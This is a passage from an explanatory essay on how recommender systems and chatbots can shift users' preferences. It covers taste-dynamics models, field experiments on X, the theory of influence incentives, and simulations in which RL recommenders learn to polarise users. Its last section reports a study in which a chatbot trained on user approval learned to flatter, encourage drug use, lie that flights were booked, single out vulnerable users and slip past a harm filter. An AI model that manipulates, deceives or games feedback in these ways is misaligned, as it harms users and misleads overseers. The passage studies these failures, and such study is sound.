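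The app now has ten ratings, which rise from 0.2 for the first video to 0.69 for the tenth. It retrains on them and recommends more football. If it tries a cookery video, the viewer rates it 0.14, which seems to confirm that football was the right choice. As with sudoku and kakuro, cookery would also have seemed right if the app had chosen it instead, because ten cookery videos would have raised the viewer's taste for cookery to 0.79.

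The loop arises because the viewer's taste changes while the app treats each new batch of ratings as a better measurement of a fixed taste. This requires no intent or long-term planning, since the app only picks the next video with the highest predicted rating.

The app's record of a person can also narrow when their taste doesn't change, because the app collects ratings only for what it shows. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) simulated many rounds of recommendation and retraining, and found that an existing bias towards popular items grew. The system recommended a smaller variety of items, users' recorded profiles shifted, and different groups of users came to look more alike. The bias grew more for women, who were a minority in the data.

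### Three rules for how taste moves

The football example uses only mere exposure, one of three rules that Curmei and colleagues take from psychology. Let θ stand for the viewer's taste, v for the position of the item the system shows, and γ for a rate between 0 and 1. The rule for mere exposure is then

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + γ(vₜ − θₜ)

Under operant conditioning, people turn towards things that were better than they expected and away from things that were worse:

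θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + γ|sₜ|(sign(sₜ)vₜ − θₜ)

Here s is the surprise, the arctangent of the difference between the viewer's rating and a weighted average of their past ratings, in which recent ones count more. (The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, but the paper's description treats a better-than-expected item as a positive surprise.) Under hedonic adaptation, taste drifts back to a fixed baseline b, whatever the system shows:

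θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + γ(b − θₜ)

In the earlier equations for adaptation, by contrast, the neutral point followed experience.

If a viewer with a taste of 0.2 for football watches a football video and γ is 0.1, mere exposure raises the taste to 0.28. Under operant conditioning, the change depends on what the viewer expected. If their past ratings averaged 0.1, the surprise is about 0.1 and the taste rises by 0.008. If they averaged 0.3, the surprise is about −0.1 and the taste falls by 0.012. A disappointment therefore changes taste more than an equally large pleasant surprise, though Curmei and colleagues suggest that real users may not show this asymmetry.

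To see what the rules produce, the researchers simulated users and a recommender that estimated their tastes from ratings. Under mere exposure, a greedy recommender soon showed the same item repeatedly, and the user's taste settled on it. When the recommender chose items at random, the user's taste fluctuated around the neutral point.

Operant conditioning produced booms and busts. At first the user was pleasantly surprised by an item, so their taste moved towards it and the greedy recommender showed it again. Their expectations then caught up until the surprise was close to zero, when one slightly disappointing rating could start a decline. The recommender kept showing the item because it still scored best, but the user's expectations fell more slowly than their ratings, so each showing disappointed them again. The user ended up bored with everything. Once their expectations had fallen far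 enough, some other kind of content pleasantly surprised them and the cycle began again.

Hedonic adaptation alone returned every user to their baseline. Combined with mere exposure, it reduced how far tastes moved but did not stop them from moving. In the football example, suppose the viewer's baseline is 0.2 and adaptation works at a tenth of the rate of exposure, as it did in the simulations. If the app shows only football, the viewer's taste for it settles at 0.93, instead of the 1 it would reach through exposure alone. If adaptation and exposure worked at the same rate, it would settle at 0.6.

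These patterns also appeared when the recommender could see users' true tastes, so estimation errors did not cause them. Curmei and colleagues did not compare the models with data from a real platform, but a platform could check their differing predictions. If a recommender mixes its choices, ratings should stay fairly steady under mere exposure even as the content changes, while under operant conditioning they should swing up and down. The researchers knew of no psychological evidence for such swings.

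### Why engagement and diversity scores can miss the change

Platforms often judge a recommender by engagement, which Curmei and colleagues measure as the average rating. In the football example, the viewer's rating rises from 0.2 to more than 0.6, although the videos are no better. The app could have recorded the same rise by finding a better match for a viewer with fixed taste.

Diversity might seem a safeguard, since a viewer whose feed has narrowed to football would score badly on it. The paper measures diversity as the entropy of what a person consumes, which is highest when they consume every item equally often. If tastes are fixed, a rule called softmax gives the best trade-off between the two scores. It chooses each item with a probability proportional to exp(β × predicted rating). When β is large, the system nearly always picks the item with the highest predicted rating, and when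 β is zero, it picks at random.

Curmei and colleagues built a recommender for users whose tastes follow what they are shown. It recommends only items that lie in the direction in which the user's taste has just moved. In simulation, it beat softmax on both ratings and diversity. Ratings were high because users' tastes followed the recommendations, and diversity was high because those tastes kept circling through the range of content. When the simulated users had fixed tastes, the same recommender did worse than softmax.

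A manager who saw only the two scores would adopt this recommender, although it scores well by withholding part of the catalogue and deliberately changing people's tastes. Curmei and colleagues consider this arguably undesirable and warn that a real algorithm could do the same thing less openly. The manager couldn't detect it from either score, because neither takes into account a person's initial tastes or how they would have changed under a different system.

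### Which assumptions lead to extremes

Several earlier models of the loop predicted that people would end up with extreme or very narrow tastes. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues modelled a user whose interest in an item rises by a fixed step when they click on it and falls by the same step when they see it but don't click. The chance of a click is a logistic function of interest. At an interest of 0.5 it is 62 per cent, so interest rises more often than it falls, and each rise makes the next more likely. At −0.5 the reverse happens. The researchers proved that interest in any item the system shows infinitely often will rise or fall without limit.

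In this model the recommender affects only how fast a user's interests drift to extremes. Jiang and colleagues simulated systems that showed five items at a time over 5,000 steps. A system that knew the user's interests exactly and always showed the top five drove those interests to extremes faster than two learning algorithms that still tried other items. Random selection was slowest, but it too eventually leads to extremes. Exploration can also speed up the drift, because it helps the system find the items whose appeal grows fastest. Jiang and colleagues recommend a steady supply of new items, so that the system can limit how often it shows any one item.

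Curmei and colleagues object to models of this kind because nobody's interest in one sort of content is unlimited. The objection only partly succeeds, because Jiang and colleagues note that their results extend to a bounded scale. The more important assumption is that the steps stay the same size and nothing pulls interest back. Under mere exposure, the steps shrink as taste approaches the content, so watching moderate videos produces a moderate taste.

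Preferences can also become extreme through biased assimilation, in which people move towards content they already lean towards and away from content they lean against. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) describes an earlier proof that a population of such people eventually polarises even if everyone sees the same randomly chosen content. A polarised audience is therefore weak evidence that personalised recommendations caused the split.

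An unchanged overall mix of opinions in an audience is weak evidence that a recommender has no influence. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023) presents a model in which a recommender can strongly affect individual opinions while their distribution across the population stays the same. If a hundred people in a town move from the political left to the right and another hundred move the other way, an opinion poll will show no change, so researchers have to follow individuals to detect the shifts.

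### Users who respond by clicking less

Most of these models treat people as passive. In *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018), for example, users are more likely to click on content close to their own views, but everything the system shows them influences them, whether or not they click. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) instead assumes that users can decline a recommendation to protect their opinions, and that it influences them only if they click.

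Opinions x and content u both run from −1 to 1, and x₀ is the person's innate opinion. After a click,

xₜ₊₁ = αx₀ + βxₜ + (1 − α − β)uₜ

and without a click,

xₜ₊₁ = (αx₀ + βxₜ) / (α + β)

Suppose a woman strongly opposes a new law, with an opinion of −1, and a news app keeps showing her articles in favour of it, with a position of 1. Let α and β both be 0.2. If she reads every article, her opinion settles at 0.5, so she ends up supporting the law. If she then stops clicking, her distance from −1 halves at every step, so her opinion moves to −0.25, then −0.63, and gradually back towards −1.

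She could also keep reading but cut down whenever her opinion has moved further from its starting point than she will accept. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that this policy keeps her opinion within that limit in the long run. She misses some articles she would have enjoyed, so the policy suits her only if she cares enough about keeping her opinion.

In a later model, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* replaces the person's own last opinion with the average opinion of their contacts. If the woman stops clicking but her friends keep reading and settle at 0.5, her own opinion settles at −0.25 instead of returning to −1, because the app still influences her through her friends.

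Both models assume that people return to an innate opinion, and the protection depends on this assumption. Under mere exposure alone, the football viewer who stopped watching would keep a taste of 0.72. The protection also requires the user to notice the drift and act on it. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite surveys in which people reported managing what they click on, but participants in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues foresaw their habit and did almost nothing about it in advance. Both models also count any departure from the first opinion as a loss, even if the woman changed her mind because the articles were right.

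### When a sleep campaign kept people awake

One field experiment tested whether a brief change in what people see can alter what a real system recommends later. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short clips for one of China's largest short-video platforms, telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For a week, the platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. in the feeds of a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user once they had received one clip.

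*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

The researchers' explanation is that the system had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have liked. Because it rarely showed them any, it collected too little data to correct the mistake. The campaign supplied that data, and the system kept recommending related videos after the boost ended. The platform had intended the opposite result, so this is good evidence that the data and retraining half of the loop can run without anyone intending it.

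The evidence about the other half is weaker, because the experiment measured use and recommendations but not taste. The extra viewing may have come from a taste users already had and the system had missed, as Luo and colleagues argue. Watching more celebrity videos could also have strengthened that taste, and the viewing records would look much the same in either case.

### Do recommendations change people?

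Other experiments have measured changes in people directly, mostly in their political attitudes. Political attitudes are part of a person's preference state, but they differ from a taste for a kind of video. Someone can develop a taste for angry political clips without changing their mind about any policy.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site the researchers had built to resemble YouTube. In the first three, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each next video from four real YouTube recommendations. For some participants, three of the four agreed with the video just watched. For the rest, two agreed and two disagreed.

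The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals who received them chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals with balanced recommendations did, and conservatives who received them chose liberal videos 12 points less often. Much of this reflects what was available, since even random choices would have produced a difference of about 12 points. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, the researchers found only two statistically significant effects of the slant, both in the same study, of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among some of the moderates. In the fourth experiment, they assigned people to video sequences that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme, and again found no substantial effect on attitudes.

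These results are precise, but the exposure was short. The average session lasted 23 minutes, and participants answered the final survey immediately afterwards. The recommendations followed a fixed rule and did not adapt to each person over weeks, so the experiments tested only one step of the loop. They give good reason to doubt that an evening of slanted videos radicalises most viewers, but little evidence about the effects of watching such videos for a year.

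A longer experiment on X found small changes in how people felt about their political opponents. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans before the 2024 election. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For seven days, it moved these posts down in some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'.

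The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than their control group did. People who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects with about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. The estimates are uncertain, and the effect for the first group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling through a feed with fewer hostile posts, but this difference was not detectable in the final survey. The researchers did not test whether the change in warmth lasted longer than a day.

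Neither change in the feed had a statistically significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. A platform that tracked only these numbers could have missed a change in its users' attitudes. The engagement score in the simulations also failed to reflect such a change.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2026) extended this approach to Facebook, X and Reddit and compared five alternative algorithms with the ordinary feeds. Of the people who installed the study's extension between July and September 2024, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 5,294 still had it the following January. According to the paper's subtitle, the researchers reduced polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". Each participant had the same algorithm throughout, so the study tested the effects of longer exposure but not whether they last after exposure ends.

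### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The strongest evidence of a lasting effect comes from an experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts a person follows, for about seven weeks in summer 2023. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could study the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

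The table gives the change in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

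All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, and it raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not measurably change in either direction.

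Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow explain much of the asymmetry. The algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and political activists, and fewer by news organisations. Some people began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feed too. At the end of the experiment, the chronological feed would have shown 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts to people whose algorithm had been switched on than to those who had stayed on the chronological feed. If people keep following these accounts after they turn the algorithm off, it still partly affects what they see, which could explain why earlier experiments that switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects.

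Still, Gauthier and colleagues inferred this persistence from two different groups of people, rather than by switching the algorithm on and then off for one group and following the same people. Users had also chosen their original feed themselves, and those who choose a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm. The results held when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

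Even if the effect lasts, the person may not have lastingly changed. Someone who follows twenty new activists sees their posts every day, so their opinions may stay changed only because the exposure continues. The sleep campaign has the same problem, because the system had already changed its recommendations by the time the platform removed the boost. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give randomly chosen people different feeds for several months, then reset the accounts they follow and give everyone the same feed. Any differences that faded would have depended on continued exposure, while any that remained would be evidence that the earlier feeds had lastingly changed the people.

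## When an AI system gains by changing what people want

The puzzle app would have done best over the twenty mornings by sending its user only crosswords, even though she preferred word searches at first. If developers reward the app for its results across all twenty mornings, it gains by sending puzzles she doesn't want yet. This works because it changes her taste. The football app also changed its viewer's taste, but only as a side effect of picking the next video.

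An AI system can gain by changing what people want whenever some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, whether or not people are glad of the change. Suppose a news app has an endless supply of angry commentary but little careful reporting. Readers who enjoy angry commentary will click more over a year, so if the developers reward the app for the year's clicks, it gains by giving other readers a taste for angry commentary too.

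In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a social media system can get more clicks by changing its users so that they are more predictable, and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. Other researchers have used simulations to test whether learning algorithms find such strategies.

### Learners that change their own data

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any case in which a learning algorithm changes the data it will later receive. For example, a recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can do better by improving its predictions or by making its audience easier to predict. The audience may change because people's interests change or because the less predictable people leave. Such shifts can also be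 useful, as when a collision warning makes a driver brake and so prevents the predicted crash.

An incentive can exist without affecting what a system learns. A system that learns only from immediate results may never discover that a sacrifice now would pay later, and Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden. They tested whether a change in the training method could reveal it, using a game in which an agent's reward depends on its current action and its previous one:

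| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more immediately, but it lowers the next reward by a whole point. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers trained agents to maximise only the current reward, so the agents should have defected, and with ordinary training they almost always did.

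The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents learned to cooperate, although the rewards had not changed. One likely reason is that agents that cooperated a step ago score better now, so the method tends to copy them. Even without this copying, a simpler learning algorithm mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but only from a starting point chosen to favour this result.

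Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic, and they used the site more if they liked what it showed them. The system had to predict which article each user would click. Population-based training made its predictions more accurate and also changed users' interests faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, and after a few hundred steps a single type usually made up nearly the whole audience.

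Because the researchers built the drift into the simulation, the result shows only that a training method can increase it. The increase appeared only when the system's accuracy exceeded 60 per cent, which suggests that weaker learners could not exploit the effect. The researchers also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the cooperation game but not on the news site.

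### Polarising users first and satisfying them later

In the news simulation, showing an article increased interest in its topic, so the system could change people's interests by showing them more of one topic. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a system would learn a less direct plan. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates people's opinions as part of a policy to maximise long-term engagement. A system can learn to do this if its recommendations affect opinions and opinions affect later clicks. It doesn't need an explicit model of anyone's opinions, since a record of clicks can be enough.

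In the simulation, a recommender sends a user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One user has a 0.4 probability of clicking on left-wing articles and 0.1 for the others. Each right-wing article tends to make a left-wing user more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a probability of 0.75, and the reverse holds for right-wing users. Centrists do not change. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from studies in which people who saw opposing views became more polarised, but they simplified it heavily.

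Suppose each right-wing article raises the 0.4 probability of a click on a left-wing article by a tenth of its current value. Thirty left-wing articles bring 12 clicks on average. If the recommender sends seven right-wing articles first, those bring only 0.7 clicks, but they raise the probability to its limit, so the remaining 23 left-wing articles bring about 17, for a total of about 18. The recommender therefore has an incentive to send the right-wing articles first. In a session of eight articles or fewer, it would do best to send only left-wing ones, because it would have too little time to make up for the lost clicks.

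The researchers trained the recommender with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the future reward from each action. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing articles. It sent mainly right-wing articles in the second quarter and mainly left-wing ones in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, while centrists mostly received what they already liked. The recommender used the same strategy with four kinds of user that were absent from its training.

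A simple rule earned similar rewards by choosing sources at random for the first ten articles and then staying with the one that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that a recommender can do about as well without exploiting user tampering, yet repeated training kept producing the polarising strategy. The comparison is imperfect because about three of the rule's ten random articles come from the opposing side and also polarise the user. The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find the polarising strategy when people respond as the researchers assumed. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that it provides little evidence about how often real recommenders do so.

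### A decision process in which the rewards change

Both simulations measured success by what users clicked on, so they could not represent a person's objection to being changed. Carroll and colleagues include such objections in a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of states the outside world can be in.
- Θ is the set of preference states the person can be in.
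- A is the set of actions the system can take.
- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the current states and the system's action.
- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the reward that a person in preference state θ assigns to a step.

T includes the person's preference dynamics. The θ in R_θ does not have to be the person's preference state at that step. For example, a sober person can have a firm opinion about whether friends should let them drive home drunk, and may judge differently after five drinks.

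Carroll and colleagues illustrate the model with a man called Bob. At each step, the system can do nothing or show him conspiracy theories. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His two preference states assign these rewards:

| Bob's preference state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
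| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, but as a conspiracy theorist he always wants to see them. A policy is optimal with respect to a preference state θ if it maximises the expected sum of R_θ over all steps. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every preference state the person can reach. Bob's case is ambiguous because his two preference states have opposite optimal policies.

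Another example from the paper has the same numbers as Bob's case but describes what could be a welcome change. A tired woman does not want her fitness app to nudge her, but a nudge would give her energy, and she would then want the nudges. Many people would judge the two cases differently, so the model can identify a conflict between preference states but cannot show which one the system should follow.

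### Influence compared with doing nothing

People's preferences change anyway, so a change does not by itself show that a system influenced someone. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with an inaction baseline, the way the person's preferences would have developed if the system had always done nothing. A policy π influences the person over H steps if

P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁ | π_noop)

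where π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy influences the person. If even one optimal policy left the person's preferences to develop as they would have anyway, the developers could choose it without losing any reward.

In Bob's case, the system gains from the change itself, but this definition also includes changes that are only side effects. Suppose developers reward an AI French tutor for its students' test scores, and everyone who learns French well also comes to love French films. Every optimal policy then changes the students' taste in films, so the tutor has an influence incentive, even though their love of films adds nothing to its reward.

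The baseline is often hard to define. For a social media feed, doing nothing might mean showing an empty page, the newest posts or an editor's selection, and each would lead to different preferences. Carroll and colleagues admit that their choice of baseline in one example is somewhat arbitrary.

### How many steps it takes to profit from changing Bob

Whether the system gains from changing Bob depends on its objective and its horizon. Under real-time reward, the person's preference state at each moment determines the reward for that step:

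U_RT = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_H₋₁(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁, s_H)

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise total clicks have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time. Bob starts in his natural state, so the totals are as follows:

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
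| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With a horizon of three or more steps, the system gains by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and waiting a step first would reduce the total reward. The system gains because real-time reward counts Bob's original objection only once but counts his new enthusiasm at every later step. If his natural preferences determined the reward throughout, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps would score −300.

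Bob's strong objection to a permanent change might justify a penalty larger than 100, enough to outweigh all the later rewards. But Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own numbers too, and neither side would have a reason to stop. Adding up the rewards also assumes that 100 points mean the same in both states, which is hard to check.

This assumption can make a system act against what a person wants even when their preferences before and after the change agree. In another of the paper's examples, a person gives 5 points when the system does nothing and 0 when it acts. Acting moves the person into a state in which they give 25 for doing nothing and 20 for acting. In both states, the person would rather the system did nothing. Over two steps, doing nothing twice earns 5 + 5 = 10, while acting once and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25, so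 a system maximising real-time reward would act. If the person has only become a more generous rater, like the patient who gives an equally bad week a higher score after a serious illness, the system has gained 15 points without improving anything for them.

### Why influence pays over a long enough horizon

Theorem 1 in Carroll and colleagues' paper shows that Bob's case follows a more general pattern. It uses the long-run average of real-time reward:

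r̄(π, s, θ) = the limit, as h grows, of (1/h) × the total U_RT over h steps

Here the system follows policy π, starting from world state s and preference state θ. Write θ_N for the person's natural preference state, θ_I for the influenced one, s₀ for the starting state of the world, and s′ for its state just after the influence. Suppose that for some policy π and some ε above zero,

r̄(π, s′, θ_I) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_N) > ε

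where the maximum covers all policies π′ that never influence the person. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon H is long enough. In other words, if the system can earn a higher long-run average after changing the person than it ever could without changing them, every optimal policy with enough time will make the change.

The proof compares a one-time loss with a continuing gain. The system takes a fixed number of steps to reach the point of influence and loses a fixed amount of reward in doing so. After that, its average advantage per step stays above ε, so its total advantage eventually exceeds the loss. When the system changes Bob, it loses 110 points at the first step, because it gets −100 instead of 10, and gains 90 points at each later step. It is 20 points behind after one later step and 70 points ahead after two.

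The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the person has exactly two preference states.
- The person starts in the natural state and changes only if the system takes a particular action, which it must be able to reach.
- Every action has a certain outcome.
- Once the person has changed, they cannot change back.

Bob's case does not strictly meet the last condition, because he returns to his natural state when the system does nothing. The arithmetic still works because the system can keep showing him conspiracy theories. For real people, whose preferences change gradually and often recover, the theorem is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular prediction. It doesn't specify how long the horizon must be before the system gains from influencing people, and it describes optimal policies, which a real learning algorithm may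 never find.

### Why a short horizon is not a cure

Limiting the horizon prevents some kinds of influence. If changing a person's mind takes fifty steps, a system trained on ten-step episodes cannot carry out the change during training. A shorter horizon can also remove the incentive to influence people even when influence remains possible. With a horizon of two, the system can still turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but it loses 20 points by doing so.

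A myopic system, which maximizes reward over only one step, can still gain from influence that is rewarded immediately, such as clickbait. Suppose a trusting reader gives 8 points to a clickbait headline and 6 to ordinary news. Clickbait leaves the reader disillusioned, and a disillusioned reader gives only 1 point to clickbait and 2 to news. One item of ordinary news restores their trust.

A myopic system sends the trusting reader clickbait for 8 points, then sends the disillusioned reader news for 2, and repeats this cycle, averaging 5 points per step. If the system plans two steps ahead and makes a new plan after each step, it always sends news and averages 6. The longer horizon removes the incentive to send clickbait because the system then counts the points it would lose later by losing the reader's trust.

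Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon may also create an incentive to encourage addictive use, which takes time to develop.

As the horizon grows, influence can become optimal and then stop being optimal. In one of the paper's constructed examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with rewards eventually falling below zero. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another example, influence is optimal for every odd horizon and suboptimal for every even one.

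It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the person would continue watching during that session. It chose one video at a time, but the watch time it maximised also depended on later videos. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company repeatedly retrains such a system on its own results, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system will eventually behave as if it had a long horizon. They caution that real predictions contain errors and that users change for other reasons too. The agents that learned to cooperate under population-based training also started out myopic.

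A myopic system may also have no incentive to keep people's preferences as they are. Krueger and colleagues consider this an advantage, because people can still change their minds in response to a good argument. An objective that rewarded the system for preserving preferences could discourage such changes and lead to lock-in.

### Does it help to include preferences in the state?

One might try to avoid the problem by treating Bob's preference state as part of the world state. The combined state would be (sₜ, θₜ), and a single reward function would cover every case, so an ordinary Markov decision process could represent the whole problem.

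But the larger state doesn't determine the reward for the step at which Bob first sees conspiracy theories, so the developers still have to choose it. If they use his preference state before that step, the reward is −100, and the result is real-time reward, which favours changing him at horizons of three or more. If they use his preference state afterwards, the reward is 100, which favours changing him even at a horizon of one.

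Carroll and colleagues also prove the converse. Developers can express any objective as an ordinary decision process by storing the full history in the state and giving the total reward at the end, but they still have to choose the objective. Including θ in the state may even make influence easier, since a system that can observe Bob's preferences can plan more precisely how to change them.

### Evidence from real systems

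Researchers would need to find two things to show that a real recommender gains by changing people: that its choices changed users' preferences, and that the change increased its reward. To show that it had learned to do so, they would also need evidence that training favoured those choices because of that effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose that a system exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. Researchers can simulate such a world but cannot create it on a real platform.

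The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues provides part of this evidence. Turning on the algorithm shifted users' political opinions and increased their engagement. But the shift in opinions may not have caused the extra engagement, and the researchers did not examine why the algorithm had learned to choose the posts it showed.

Some real systems have the relevant kind of objective. Carroll and colleagues cite real uses of reinforcement learning to increase engagement and purchases, and Kasirzadeh and Evans name Facebook among the companies that have adopted it. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether real recommenders had learned to exert harmful long-term influence. They described clickbait and flattery by chatbots as consistent with their theory, but neither is strong evidence that a system has learned to change people's preferences. A misleading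 headline can get a click, and a compliment can get a good rating, without changing what the person wants.

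## Language models trained on human approval

A chatbot that earns good ratings by flattering its user might, over several weeks, also make the user want more flattery. RLHF rewards the flattery directly, because people rate an answer after reading it. Evidence about the change in what users want comes from longer trials, mostly from 2025 and 2026.

### Rating an answer after reading it

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should leave her job and open a café. One answer points out that her savings would cover only four months' rent. The other praises her courage and says her savings are plenty. If a friend described both answers to her beforehand, she would rate the frank one 8 out of 10 and the flattering one 3. But when she reads them, the frank answer leaves her deflated and she rates it 6, while the flattering one leaves her hopeful and she rates it 9.

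In the notation for preference dynamics, θ₀ is her preference state before reading and f(θ₀, a) is her state after reading answer a. The company records

rating of a = R_θ₁(a), where θ₁ = f(θ₀, a)

Each answer helps shape the preferences by which the user then rates it. This matches the version of Bob's case in which the reward depends on his preferences after the step, so changing them can increase the reward even at a horizon of one. Paid raters who compare two answers side by side are somewhat better protected, because they judge both in the same preference state and usually have no personal stake in the question, such as owning the café. Users who rate an answer with a thumbs-up button have neither protection.

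The flattering answer may affect her briefly or permanently. If she would still ask for frankness before her next conversation, the answer swayed one judgement, but if she would now ask for encouragement, it changed her preferences more lastingly. Swaying her judgement is enough for RLHF to favour flattery, even if her preferences stay the same.

### Training on simulated users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of how far this can go. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models decided whether those users would press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made the approved answers more likely.

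The simulated users had weaknesses that the researchers thought plausible in at least some people. Some wanted to take drugs or steal, and approved of a chatbot that supported them. Others asked the chatbot to book a flight but could not see that the booking tool had failed. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging the drug use and telling users it had booked flights when it had not. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.

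At first, every simulated user had such a weakness. The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while it gave the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions did not call the vulnerable users gullible. Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling, because someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable user.

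Two attempts to prevent the problem had limited success. Adding standard safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when they made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather, which the filter was less likely to flag as harmful.

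The researchers wrote the weaknesses into the simulated users, so the experiment shows that a standard training method can find and exploit such weaknesses, but not how many real people have them. Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues, which found that RLHF led models to mislead human raters on factual and coding questions.

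The simulated conversations lasted one or two turns, and nothing about the users carried over to another day, so the experiment could not test for lasting changes in preference. The smoking conversations came closest, because simulated users who tried the harmful activity enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, though the researchers call this set-up unrealistic. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the behaviour got no worse. The manipulation they found came from nearly myopic training.

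### When training amplifies agreement

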